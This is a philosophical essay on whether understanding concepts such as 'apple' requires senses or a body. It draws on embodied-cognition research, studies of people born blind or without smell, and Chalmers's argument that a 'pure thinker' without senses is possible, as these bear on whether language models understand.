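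The most direct evidence comes from people who have never been able to perform certain actions. Ostarek and Bottini report that people born without hands generally understand and remember hand actions as well as other people do, although one study found that their short-term memory for these actions was poorer. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) finds that people born without arms recognise mimed hand actions efficiently, but concludes that being able to simulate an action helps in difficult conditions. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) reports that some people with facial paralysis from birth are good at recognising expressions they have never been able to make.

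A team in Russia has found larger effects in children. *Embodied language and early motor restriction* (Kadieva, Blagoveshchensky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the team's studies of children whose arm movements had been restricted since birth or earlier, by nerve injuries during delivery or by a condition that stiffens the joints. These children were worse than other children at naming pictured actions and listing action words. The team also recorded brain responses to words that unexpectedly interrupted a repeated sound. Responses to hand verbs were late and weak, while those to leg verbs and invented words were normal.

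An embodied theory would predict that contrast. However, the children also had trouble naming objects and listing animals, and their working memory was poorer. Kadieva and colleagues acknowledge that time in hospital and less play with other children might explain some of this. The children's grasp of hand actions was also weaker but not absent.

*Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language* (2023), another consensus paper, calls the evidence from people with sensory and motor impairments mixed. The evidence on movement best fits the possibility that simulation is useful but not necessary. Ostarek and Bottini agree that people can understand actions without simulating the movements, but warn against concluding that people need no simulation at all. Someone born without hands has seen other people use theirs, and may be simulating how the action looks.

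This matters for the apple argument because it separates embodiment from sensory contact. If watching people peel apples is enough to understand "peel", then understanding the word doesn't require peeling them, though it may require seeing. A better test would take a concept that only one sense can provide, such as colour, and examine how people born blind understand it.

### Anger, truth and "or"

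Words such as "truth", "or" and "justice" are the hardest cases for the strong version of the theory, because they don't seem to involve any sensory experience that the mind could re-run.

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that we understand abstract things through concrete ones. We describe arguments as wars, in which people attack positions and defend claims, and anger as hot liquid in a closed container, so an angry person boils and explodes. They held that these metaphors shape how we think as well as how we talk. If so, even abstract thought would depend indirectly on bodily experience.

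Barsalou shares their aim but thinks that metaphor can't be the full explanation. Someone who knew only that anger is like an exploding liquid would not know what anger is. She would already need to know something about anger to work out which features of the liquid correspond to which features of anger. When we say that John exploded, we may not be thinking about liquids, because "explode" may have acquired a second meaning.

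His own account relies on inner experience. Anger involves noticing that something has blocked a goal, having a strong feeling, and wanting to do something about it, all of which a person can store and re-run. To explain truth, he imagines someone who hears that a balloon is above a cloud, simulates the scene, then looks outside and finds that the simulation fits. After many such experiences, she can simulate the match itself, which is what she means by "true". He traces "or" to cases such as trying to remember what stood between a tree and a barn, and picturing first a horse and then a cow.

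Barsalou grants that these proposals show only how people could represent abstract concepts, not how they do. His early evidence was a pilot study in which people mentioned events and inner states more often when describing truth and magic than when describing cars and watermelons. Glenberg and Kaschak's original experiments seemed to add support because they found their effect for abstract sentences as well as concrete ones, as *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the “Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect”* (2021) notes. The failed replication has greatly weakened that evidence.

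Barsalou also limits his account of truth to one everyday sense of the word. The statement that there is no largest prime number is true, but there is no scene to compare it with. He suggests that people learn formal reasoning by watching someone manipulate symbols on paper and then simulating the same moves. This may describe how a student passes an exam, but it sounds much like what Searle does in the Chinese room, where he manipulates symbols by their shapes. If picturing these moves is enough to understand a proof, it is hard to see why a computer that manipulates the same symbols could not understand it too.

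### Skill and what can't be written down

Barsalou changes what mental representations are made of, but he still explains thinking as the use of representations. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected that explanation. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, he argued that intelligence rests on bodily skill and on background know-how that nobody could write down as a list of facts. A learner driver follows rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver just responds to the road. In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, an interview in the magazine The Philosopher, Wolfendale (2021) illustrates this way of thinking with the idea that making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen is a more typical use of human intelligence than proving a theorem.

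The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had hoped that a few million facts would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus replied that the difficulty lay in knowing which facts mattered in a given situation, and he believed that computers would fail because they couldn't do this. Wolfendale illustrates the problem with a program that uses logical deduction to work out how to cook an omelette. Someone has to specify that turning up the heat will cook the eggs faster, and that rain outside will make no difference.

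This prediction no longer holds for language models, at least where the task is to answer in words. Durt, Froese and Fuchs conceded this in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, when the best-known examples were GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and models have improved a great deal since. They concluded that Dreyfus had tied humanlike behaviour too closely to understanding. In their view, language models don't understand anything. They argue that the models succeed because people rely heavily on shared patterns when they speak and write, and a system that captures those patterns can rearrange them in ways that make sense to a reader. They compare language to a glove that the movements of many hands have shaped, and that now shapes how each new hand moves.

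This plausibly explains how models can learn so much from text, but it doesn't show that they lack understanding. The network that learned Othello also succeeded by capturing patterns in lists of moves, and it captured them by building a representation of the board. We would still need to know what a language model builds when it captures the patterns in our talk about apples.

Another version of the argument from skill is compatible with the success of chatbots. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. Most people can judge how hard to squeeze an apple without bruising it but couldn't say how much force they use. No text will state knowledge that nobody can put into words. A model might still pick up some of it indirectly, since people also follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and models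 learn those rules from sentences that follow them without stating them. But text is likely to contain much less information about how to squeeze, because writing a sentence requires grammatical skill but not skill in handling objects.

Whether lacking this skill also means lacking knowledge depends on what know-how is. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. If we always had to consult a fact before acting intelligently, consulting that fact would itself be an act we could do well or badly, so we would have to consult another fact first, and so on without end.

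Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in 2001 that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On this view, called intellectualism, knowing how to peel an apple is knowing of a particular way that it is a way to peel an apple. They answer Ryle's regress by denying that we must consult a fact before acting on it. They also separate know-how from ability, since a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play but no longer can.

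This seems to help a system without a body, since lacking hands would not by itself stop it from knowing how to peel an apple. But Stanley and Williamson also require the person to think of the way of peeling in a practical manner, not just as "the way that woman is doing it". Otherwise anyone who pointed at a skilled peeler and said "like that" would know how to peel. The pianist presumably thinks of playing in this manner because she used to play. A text-only model has no such past, so a critic can accept that know-how is knowledge of facts and still deny that the model has it.

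### A body with something at stake

Enactivists go further than Dreyfus by arguing that meaning begins with life. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Varela and Thompson later tied it closely to biology. They argued that a living thing must keep rebuilding itself with material from its surroundings or die, so some things are good for it and others are bad. One of their favourite examples is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. A chemist can describe the sugar molecules without mentioning food, because they are food only in relation to an organism that needs them. On this view, an apple can't matter to a computer as it does to a hungry person, because the computer doesn't need to eat and isn't harmed by being wrong.

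This is the strongest form of embodiment, since neither a camera nor a robot arm would give a machine such needs. It explains well why living things care about their surroundings, but it explains less well what it takes to understand apples. The bacterium needs sugar but has no idea what sugar is, so having something at stake is not enough for understanding. An enactivist can answer that it is still necessary, because a creature to which nothing mattered would have no reason to distinguish apples from everything else. That explains why concepts arose in living things, but it doesn't show that a system trained on their language must have needs of its own before it can use those concepts. To reach that conclusion, enactivists need a separate argument that meaning can't be passed on through language.

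### From human minds to all minds

Even if the evidence had turned out better for Barsalou, and every human concept consisted of re-used sensing and acting, the apple argument would still need another premise. Because it is about machines, it would have to show that nothing could understand apples in a different way from people.

Wolfendale thinks that writers on embodiment often fail to separate claims about how the human mind works from claims about how any possible mind must work, or what makes a capacity possible from what limits it. For example, people locate sounds using shortcuts that depend on the distance between their ears, but a creature without ears might still be able to know where a sound came from. Our senses and bodies may have first enabled us to think about the world without limiting what we can think about now. He points out that a blind mathematician and a sighted one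 can think about the same twisted shape, and he expects that humans, aliens and AI systems could work together in the same way.

This defence of abstraction works best for mathematics, where agreement on definitions and proofs can show that people are thinking about the same thing. A definition of "apple" leaves out much of what people know about apples, so Wolfendale's examples don't establish that a mind without senses would understand apples equally well. But the examples do show that claims about human minds can't be extended to all minds without an argument.

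Barsalou holds that creatures with different senses will have different concepts, and that even people's concepts differ slightly, since no two people see yellow in exactly the same way. He thinks a computer could have perceptual symbols of its own if it stored and re-ran the states of its cameras and other devices. Its concepts would be "distinctly nonhuman", and he doubts that they would come close to human intelligence, but he doesn't say that it would have no concepts.

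A proponent could fill the gap by defining understanding as what humans do when they understand. Premise 1 might then be true, but the conclusion would only be that machines don't understand apples the way humans do, which most defenders of language models already accept. Block's Martians, who behave as we do but have a different psychology, would also lack understanding under this definition.

The alternative is to argue that only sensing and acting could connect a mind's concepts to the world. Barsalou comes close to this when he cites the symbol grounding problem against amodal symbols. But Coelho Mollo and Millière have proposed another connection, through training that rewards a system for getting the facts right, and we can't find out whether their proposal works by experimenting on the human motor cortex. A philosopher who wants to show that every possible thinker needs senses has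 to argue from what thought is. Aquinas argued this way, though he concluded that angels can think without senses.

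## What people who lack a sense understand

People born without one of the senses provide the nearest thing to a natural test of premise 1. If understanding something requires sensing it, people blind from birth should not understand colour.

Locke thought that blind people could not understand colour words. In his *Essay* he tells of a studious blind man who had consulted books and friends about light and colours, and who announced that he now understood what scarlet was. When a friend asked what it was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concluded that no definition can teach the meaning of a word for a simple idea such as scarlet, because the idea can enter the mind only through the eyes. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, recall another of his examples, in which a blind person learns to say that marigolds are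 yellow but thinks "yellow" refers to their texture.

The trumpet story is one anecdote, and the answer makes some sense, since sighted people also talk about loud colours. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* quotes a very different case, which the Andalusian scholar Ibn Tufayl imagined five centuries earlier. His blind man knows a city so well that he can walk through it without a guide, but he knows colours only from what people tell him. When he gains his sight, nothing contradicts what he believed, and the colours are as people had described them. He gains a new visual world and great joy.

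Early educational psychologists agreed with Locke. They called blind people's talk of colour and light "verbalism", because they thought the words meant nothing to the speakers. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published studies of blind children that suggested the words did have meaning for them. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019), Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues describe one of these children, a four-year-old called Kelli. When someone told her to look, she held out her hands. When asked to stop her mother from seeing an object, she put it in her pocket. She also knew that colour is a property of physical things, and that sighted people could perceive it but she couldn't.

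### Red, orange and "sparkle"

Several researchers have asked blind adults how similar pairs of colours are. On average, the answers form the colour wheel, in which red is close to orange, orange to yellow, and so on round to violet. Some individuals reproduce the wheel, but others give answers that are far from it. Bedny and colleagues infer that people can learn how colours relate without seeing them, but that seeing them is a particularly efficient way to learn. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age even think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

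Bedny and colleagues ran a much larger test with verbs. They asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate 2,041 pairs of verbs by how similar they were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some verbs described ways of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and others ways of giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow". The researchers compared each group's ratings with those of 266 other sighted people. A correlation of 1 would mean that two groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. For verbs of looking, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group, and for verbs of light it was 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups rated "stare" as similar to "gawk" and different from verbs for quick looks, such as "peek". They also distinguished a steady glow from a twinkle, and a glow from a blaze.

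A sceptic could say that the blind participants had only learned which words other people use together, which is how proponents of the apple argument explain a language model's success. Bedny and colleagues think this is unlikely to be all the participants had learned. They point out that similarity ratings predict how people do on other tasks, such as sorting things into categories, and that blind people define these words well and use them sensibly in conversation. They also cite evidence that blind and sighted people use the same brain regions to draw conclusions from sentences about seeing. The first two replies also apply to a language model, which can categorise, define and converse. Anyone who accepts them for blind people but not for models needs to explain what else the model lacks.

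These verbs may also be easier for blind people to understand than colour words. A peek differs from a stare, and a glow from a flash, in how brief, intense or intermittent it is, and blind people know these qualities from hearing and touch. But nothing they can hear or touch corresponds to the difference between red and green.

### Elephants with fur

Kim and colleagues tested what blind people know about how animals look. They asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into groups by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words, using an index from 0 to 1 that is higher when people use few words and choose the same ones.

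| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind participants did worst on colour. Sighted participants grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink, but the blind participants' sorting did not show these groups. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them, since they should then have done best on colour, which is the easiest to describe.

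Kim and colleagues think that blind people infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Asked whether various animals had skin, fur, feathers or scales, half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur and 30% said the same of elephants, which is a reasonable guess about a mammal. More than half said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so the blind participants were more often right. Inference doesn't work well for colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep have little in common apart from being white.

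Locke had another explanation, which Kim and colleagues can't rule out. He thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, because she has felt other shapes, but couldn't learn its colour this way. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect "white" with her memory of white things, while a blind person can connect it only with other words.

Blind and sighted people understand objects that fit in the hand more similarly than they understand animals such as hippos, which most people have never handled. Peelen, He and colleagues (2014), in *Nonvisual and visual object shape representations in occipitotemporal cortex*, found that the two groups gave very similar ratings of the shapes of 33 familiar objects. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a more recent experiment in which blind and sighted people mimed objects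 and listed their features, found the largest differences for animals. When miming a banana, people in both groups might begin by peeling it.

Blind people can also know the colours of fruit without making much use of them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a 2007 study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but the group didn't use colour when sorting them. They may know that cherries are red only as a fact that rarely affects anything else they think. This supports the view that their understanding of fruit is partial in one respect, but they may also have ignored colour simply because it doesn't help a blind person find the ripe fruit in a bowl.

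### Why stop signs are red

Knowing what colour an object is differs from knowing why it has that colour. Judy Kim and another team tested both kinds of knowledge in 2021, in experiments described in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021). Only half of the 20 blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. But the groups largely agreed about how colour works. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders use for power. Nobody could have remembered facts about those objects, so both groups must have reasoned from the kind of thing each one was. When explaining why objects such as stop signs have their colours, about half of each group cited convention,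 and about a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see.

Trott mentions that some blind participants in this research thought polar bears are black, and explained that this helps the bears absorb heat in the cold. Their answer was wrong but well reasoned, and polar bears do have black skin under their white fur.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of reasoning when they asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave fairy-tale books more colours than instruction manuals, and fruit sweets more than painkillers. One blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. The guesses correlated with other people's ratings of how much it would help each object to have many colours,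 at 0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group.

On the model account, this is good evidence of understanding. Blind people represent how colour depends on growth, purpose and custom, and they apply that representation to objects they have never come across. But *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* cites a handful of studies that found differences between blind and sighted people in how they understand some colour terms, as well as concepts such as transparency and perspective.

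### Two kinds of colour knowledge

Brain scans suggest that sighted people store what they know about colour in two ways. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared sighted people with people who had been blind from birth or early life. A region in the left temporal lobe represented the colours of objects in both groups, while the visual cortex represented them only in the sighted group. Wang and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in the temporal lobe comes from language and reasoning, and the knowledge in the visual cortex comes from the senses.

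This fits the weak version of Barsalou's theory, in which some concepts consist partly of re-used perception. A blind person's concept of red lacks that part but still exists. We can't tell from the scans how much the visual part adds to a sighted person's understanding. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* mentions classic cases of patients who lost their knowledge of object colours after damage to areas that included parts of the visual system, so the visual part probably adds something.

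People born blind seem to treat a rainbow as a physical thing that they cannot perceive. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* summarises a brain-imaging experiment by Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, in which blind people's brains responded differently to "rainbow" than to "rain", which they can feel, and also differently than to "freedom". The popular comparison that blind people know what "red" means in the way that everyone knows what "justice" means, by hearing and reading about it, is therefore only partly right. BPS Research Digest's article on the experiment, *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019), repeats that comparison.

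### People who can't smell an apple

Smell tests the apple argument more directly than sight does, because much of what we call an apple's taste is smell. Psychologists have compared people who had lost their sense of smell with people who could smell normally. The two groups did equally well at telling real odour and taste words from invented ones and at judging how similar the words were in meaning. Those who couldn't smell remembered odour words better.

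However, these people had smelled things before they lost the sense. The result shows that someone can still understand "musty" after losing her sense of smell, but not that she could have learned what it means without ever smelling anything. A better test needs people born without a sense of smell, which is relatively rare (Joshi, Han and colleagues, 2020, *Neural processing of olfactory-related words*). In one experiment, such people listed the properties of things and sorted words according to smell. Their answers were broadly similar to other people's, with some differences in how they thought about smells. Even they experience apples through other senses, since they can taste whether one is sweet or sour and feel it crunch.

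There is another reason for caution about these results. In *An Exception to Mental Simulation*, Speed and Majid asked people with a normal sense of smell to hold a word in mind while they heard a sound or smelled an odour. A sound that didn't match the word slowed their recall of it, which suggests that they were simulating the sound. The researchers found no comparable effect on memory for odours. If most people make little use of smell when they understand words like "musty", we shouldn't expect people who can't smell to do worse on tests of such words. The lack of an effect for odours is evidence against the claim that understanding these words depends on simulating the smell, but it also means that the tests may miss whatever smelling does contribute.

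Someone without a sense of smell could get full marks on a vocabulary test and still lack the connections that smells give people to places, past times and those they love. *Experiences of living without a sense of smell* (Stafford, Nunkoosing and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 11 people, who talked about these connections and about isolation and insecurity. One compared the condition to being behind glass.

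### Seeing a shape for the first time

In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux, whose wife had gone blind, wrote to Locke about an imagined man, born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, Molyneux asked, could he tell which was which just by looking? Both men thought he couldn't.

Surgeons can now cure some kinds of blindness present from birth, such as blindness caused by cataracts (Wall Street Journal, 2017). In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and their colleagues reported tests on five young people in India soon after such operations. The patients felt an object and then tried to pick it out by sight from a pair. They did little better than guessing, although they could match one seen object with another. The researchers later retested some of the patients, who had improved a great deal.

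So gaining sight is probably harder than Ibn Tufayl imagined when he wrote that nothing would look wrong to his blind man. But the patients knew the shapes by touch and hadn't yet learned what they looked like, so their failure doesn't show that they hadn't understood them. By the same reasoning, if a text-only model given a camera couldn't pick out an apple, that alone wouldn't show that it had understood nothing about apples.

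### Helen Keller at the pump

An illness left the American writer Helen Keller deaf and blind at 19 months. She learned language mostly through words people spelled into her hand, and later earned a university degree. According to Thorbecke, people in debates about AI often cite her as evidence that language is the best route to building machines as intelligent as humans.

Thorbecke uses Keller's own account of her breakthrough to argue the opposite. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "w-a-t-e-r" on one of Keller's palms while water ran over her other hand. Keller wrote that she then knew the word meant the "wonderful cool something" she was feeling. She was connecting the word with a sensation, not just with other words.

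Keller's case is weak evidence for either side. She had seen and heard for a year and a half, and by her own account she had kept a baby word for water. She still had touch, taste and smell, so she could hold an apple, bite it and learn its name. Her life shows how much a person can learn through language when she has some senses to start from, but not what language would do for someone who had none. The scene at the pump doesn't show that every word needs its own sensation, because Keller also wrote about colours, which she couldn't have learned about by touch. Her description of the scene is also a memory, published about 16 years later.

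### Other senses and a body

Blind people and language models have more differences than similarities. A person blind from birth can hear, touch, taste and smell. She uses her body to move around and handle things, and she has felt experience. She learned her first words from people who were in the same room and cared whether she understood. Trott thinks the research on blindness weakens the case for embodiment, but warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable, and mentions an essay in which Emily Bender explains why the analogy is bad.

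Other senses can supply much of what sight usually provides. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as size and shape "remappable", because people usually learn them by looking but can also learn them by touch. Blind people also inherit brains shaped by the evolution of ancestors who could see. The same paper cites evidence that a brain area involved in vision represents object shape in both blind and sighted people. A text-only model has neither the other senses nor that inheritance.

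The analogy works best for colour. As Hauptman and colleagues point out, colour has no counterpart in hearing or touch, so blind people have to learn about it largely through language, as a text-only model does. When the researchers gave their questions about colourful objects to a text-only version of GPT-4, its guesses correlated with those of individual blind and sighted people at 0.5 on average, while individual blind people's guesses correlated with those of a sighted group at 0.59. But a blind person still has an advantage over the model. To work out that a stop sign should be easy to see, she uses what she knows about roads, drivers and danger, some of which she learned by crossing streets.

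Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that nobody can understand a thing or a property without having sensed it. People who have never seen colour know how colours relate to one another, what causes them and what they are for. The weaker claim that a missing sense leaves a person's understanding incomplete still holds. Blind people are less sure which things have which colours, and many of them give colour little weight when they compare fruit. Blind children also start to speak later. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, compared 40 blind children with several thousand sighted ones and found that the blind children's vocabulary was about half a year behind on average.

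The findings also count against the claim that "red" means nothing to a person who has never seen red. They don't affect Masi's broader claim that meaning requires consciousness, or the claim that understanding requires a body, because all the participants were conscious and had bodies.

A proponent of the apple argument can also fall back on the version suggested by Harnad's work on dictionaries, which requires experience of enough things to ground a base set of words. Blind people easily meet this requirement through their other senses. On this version, a text-only model's problem is that it has never sensed anything, not that it has never tasted an apple. No human case can test that claim, because nobody grows up without any senses.

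## Whether thought is possible without any senses

To find out whether a mind could think without any senses, philosophers have had to imagine one. Chalmers does so in order to answer a more general relative of the apple argument:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

A defender of language models could dispute the first premise, because many models are now multimodal and even text is a kind of input. Chalmers concentrates on the second premise, which he calls the sense-thought thesis: necessarily, if someone thinks at a given time, she was able to sense at that time or earlier. The words "or earlier" allow for a person who loses every sense and continues to think with the concepts she already has.

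The human version of the thesis, which says only that people need senses to think, may be true of everyone who has ever lived. A baby born with no working senses, not even a sense of its own body, would very probably never learn to think. The unrestricted version, which covers every possible thinker, is the only one that applies to machines, and Chalmers rejects it.

He defines sensing broadly to make the thesis as plausible as possible. A system senses if it receives signals from outside, has sensory experiences, or uses picture-like representations. To refute the thesis, he therefore needs a mind with no inputs, sensations or mental images, not just one without eyes and ears.

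### The floating man

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna described a case close to thought without any senses. He imagined a man who comes into existence all at once, fully grown and floating in still air, with his eyes veiled and his limbs not touching one another. Avicenna says the man would still affirm that he exists, but not that he has limbs or that anything exists around him.

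On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Matthew of Aquasparta, a later medieval philosopher, used the floating man to argue that self-awareness doesn't depend on knowledge from the senses. But the example doesn't refute the sense-thought thesis, which requires only that a thinker have senses. The floating man has working eyes behind the veil and limbs that could feel each other, and he may also sense his posture and be able to form mental images. At most, the example shows that someone could think without using his senses.

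Chalmers imagines a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and can't even form images. Uriah Kriegel's fictional character Zoe, a mathematical genius with no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotion, comes close. But she can still process sensory information, and she had sensory experiences in the past. Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake* describes an AI system that gradually begins to think without any senses, except perhaps for voices in its head. Without the voices, it would be a pure thinker.

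### A mind that knows only arithmetic

To keep the case simple, Chalmers starts with a pure thinker that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He leaves out geometry, which may depend on a sense of space. His argument then runs as follows:

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.
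3. We have found no such reason here.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the unrestricted thesis is false.

The "unless" in Premise 2 is necessary because people can conceive of things that are impossible. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof can imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, though no such number exists. We might be making the same mistake about the pure thinker. When we imagine it working through a proof, we may only be imagining a system that rearranges symbols, like Searle in the Chinese room, and then assuming that it understands them.

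That worry shows the argument can't be conclusive, but it doesn't make the two cases equivalent. Euclid derived a contradiction from the assumption that there is a largest prime, whereas nobody has derived one from the assumption that something thinks about numbers without ever having sensed anything.

A defender of the thesis can reply that thought may require senses because of a fact about the world that imagination can't reveal. Before modern chemistry, people could conceive of water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible because water is H₂O. Thinking might have a hidden nature too. Suppose scientists found that all human thinking involves a certain brain state, T, and that T depends on the ability to sense. They might conclude that thinking just is T. A system without T might then do something that looked very similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking", but it would not be thinking.

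Chalmers replies that our concept of thinking isn't so tied to human beings, as Block's Martian example also suggests. He adds that an AI system that could schmink would be on a par with a human who could think. I find this persuasive for thoughts about arithmetic, where it is hard to say what the schminker would be missing, but less so for thoughts about the taste of apples, where the obvious candidate is the experience of tasting them.

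### Strong and weak theories

Several existing theories might supply the missing link between thought and the senses. Chalmers's response is to separate a strong version of each, which covers all thought, from a weak version, which covers only some:

| Theory | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Every concept consists partly of sensory states | Some do, such as "red" |
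| Externalism | All thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings | Some does, such as thought about water |
| Extended mind | All thinking partly consists of using outside tools | Some does, such as remembering with a notebook |
| Embodied mind | All thinking partly consists of bodily processes | Some does |
| Enactive mind | All thinking partly consists of movement | Some does |

Only the strong versions would rule out the arithmetical thinker, and Chalmers finds each much less plausible than its weak counterpart. Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz defend strong concept empiricism, but Chalmers reports that the evidence favours concepts with no sensory component in areas such as mathematics. That evidence is about humans, and Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have such concepts.

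Externalists have good examples involving water and arthritis. A person could even have the concept "two" by deferring to other people, but that doesn't show that she must. A being that relied on nobody could apparently still think that two plus two is four. Chalmers and Andy Clark, who proposed the extended mind, argued that some outside processes should count as thinking because they work like inner ones. Their argument depends on the assumption that some thinking happens entirely inside the head. As for the last two theories, doing arithmetic may require mental acts, but it is hard to see why it would require the ability to move.

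Chalmers calls these arguments quick and far from conclusive, and admits that someone might discover that thought has a hidden nature that ties it to sensing. But his opponents claim that all thought requires the senses, so a single example of arithmetical thought without them would refute the claim.

### What a pure thinker could think

The historian of philosophy Catherine Wilson suggested that a soul without a body would be "numb and inert", capable at most of imageless thought and intellectual memory. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker wouldn't be much fun, but he thinks it could have a rich intellectual life. It could think "I think, therefore I am", because the idea of itself and ideas such as "judge" and "therefore" don't seem to need the senses. He says the same of "object", "part", "law", "chance" and "truth".

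It could also use these concepts to think about the world outside itself. It could suppose that other thinkers exist, or that something causes its thoughts. It could form a scientific hypothesis, such as that three quantities exist and vary together according to a certain law. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science to explain their order. Without that ability it could only speculate, since it would have no evidence about anything beyond what pure reasoning can establish.

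A pure thinker would still lack much of what we know. It couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or know how to ride a bicycle. It could describe space mathematically, as physicists do, but would lack whatever part of our idea of space comes from seeing and moving around. It couldn't single out an object as "that one". It could form the description "a person with such-and-such characteristics", but that is not the same as thinking of Barack Obama, which seems to require some connection to him. Chalmers concludes that it would know only the structure of the outside world.

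A pure thinker could think about much more if it had language. Chalmers imagines one that can also take in and produce sentences, delivered directly as text rather than through eyes or ears. It could learn history and science from what others told it. It could begin to think about Obama or water after receiving sentences about them, since a shared language can connect a speaker to things she has never encountered. If someone told it "That person is hungry", it could use "that person" to refer to whomever the speaker meant. But sentences about red things would still give it only a partial understanding of "red", like that of Mary, the colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

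For four words, the results are roughly these:

| Word | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| "Seven" | Full grasp | Full grasp |
| "Cause" | Probably full grasp | Probably full grasp |
| "Apple" | At most an abstract description that happens to fit apples | Can think about apples and know a great deal about them, but not fully grasp how they look, feel or taste |
| "Sweet" | At most a position in a pattern of unknown qualities | Can use the word and reason with it, but understands it only in part |

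It is less certain that a pure thinker could have the concept "cause" than the concept "seven". In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that we are directly aware of causation in experience. If we learn what causing is by pushing things and feeling them push back, a pure thinker could not learn it that way, though it might still notice one thought leading to another.

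None of this shows that any language model thinks. Chalmers stipulates that a pure thinker can think, and he says that other objections to machine thought need separate answers. In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, slides for a debate held two months after the lecture, Chalmers (2023) distinguished behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He thought that the models of the time might do the first but not the second, and that whether they "really" understood was partly a question about words. The possibility of a pure thinker is also compatible with Masi's view that meaning requires consciousness, because Chalmers imagines the thinker as conscious, with experiences of reasoning but none of sensing.

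### Meaning from conceptual role

Even if a pure thinker is possible, we need to explain what gives its thoughts their content. Many philosophers say that a concept gets its content from its conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and associations that links it to other concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of "brother". Understanding the word means being prepared to infer that a male sibling is a brother, and that a brother has parents.

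One argument for this view is that responding to a thing isn't enough for having a concept of it. A thermostat responds to temperature but has no concept of temperature. Likewise, reacting to red things isn't enough to grasp "red". A person must also know that whatever is red all over is coloured and is not blue. Another argument is that two terms can refer to the same thing and still contribute differently to our thinking. For example, a cook may believe that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does.

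Rudolf Carnap proposed a theory of this kind in the 1930s, and Wilfrid Sellars developed it in the 1950s. Sellars also included steps from perception into language, such as saying "That's an apple" on seeing one, and steps from language into action, such as picking the apple after saying "I'll pick it". Philosophers call a theory long-armed if it includes such steps and short-armed if it includes only links between concepts. A text-only model has no perceptual steps of the ordinary kind, so the short-armed theory suits it best.

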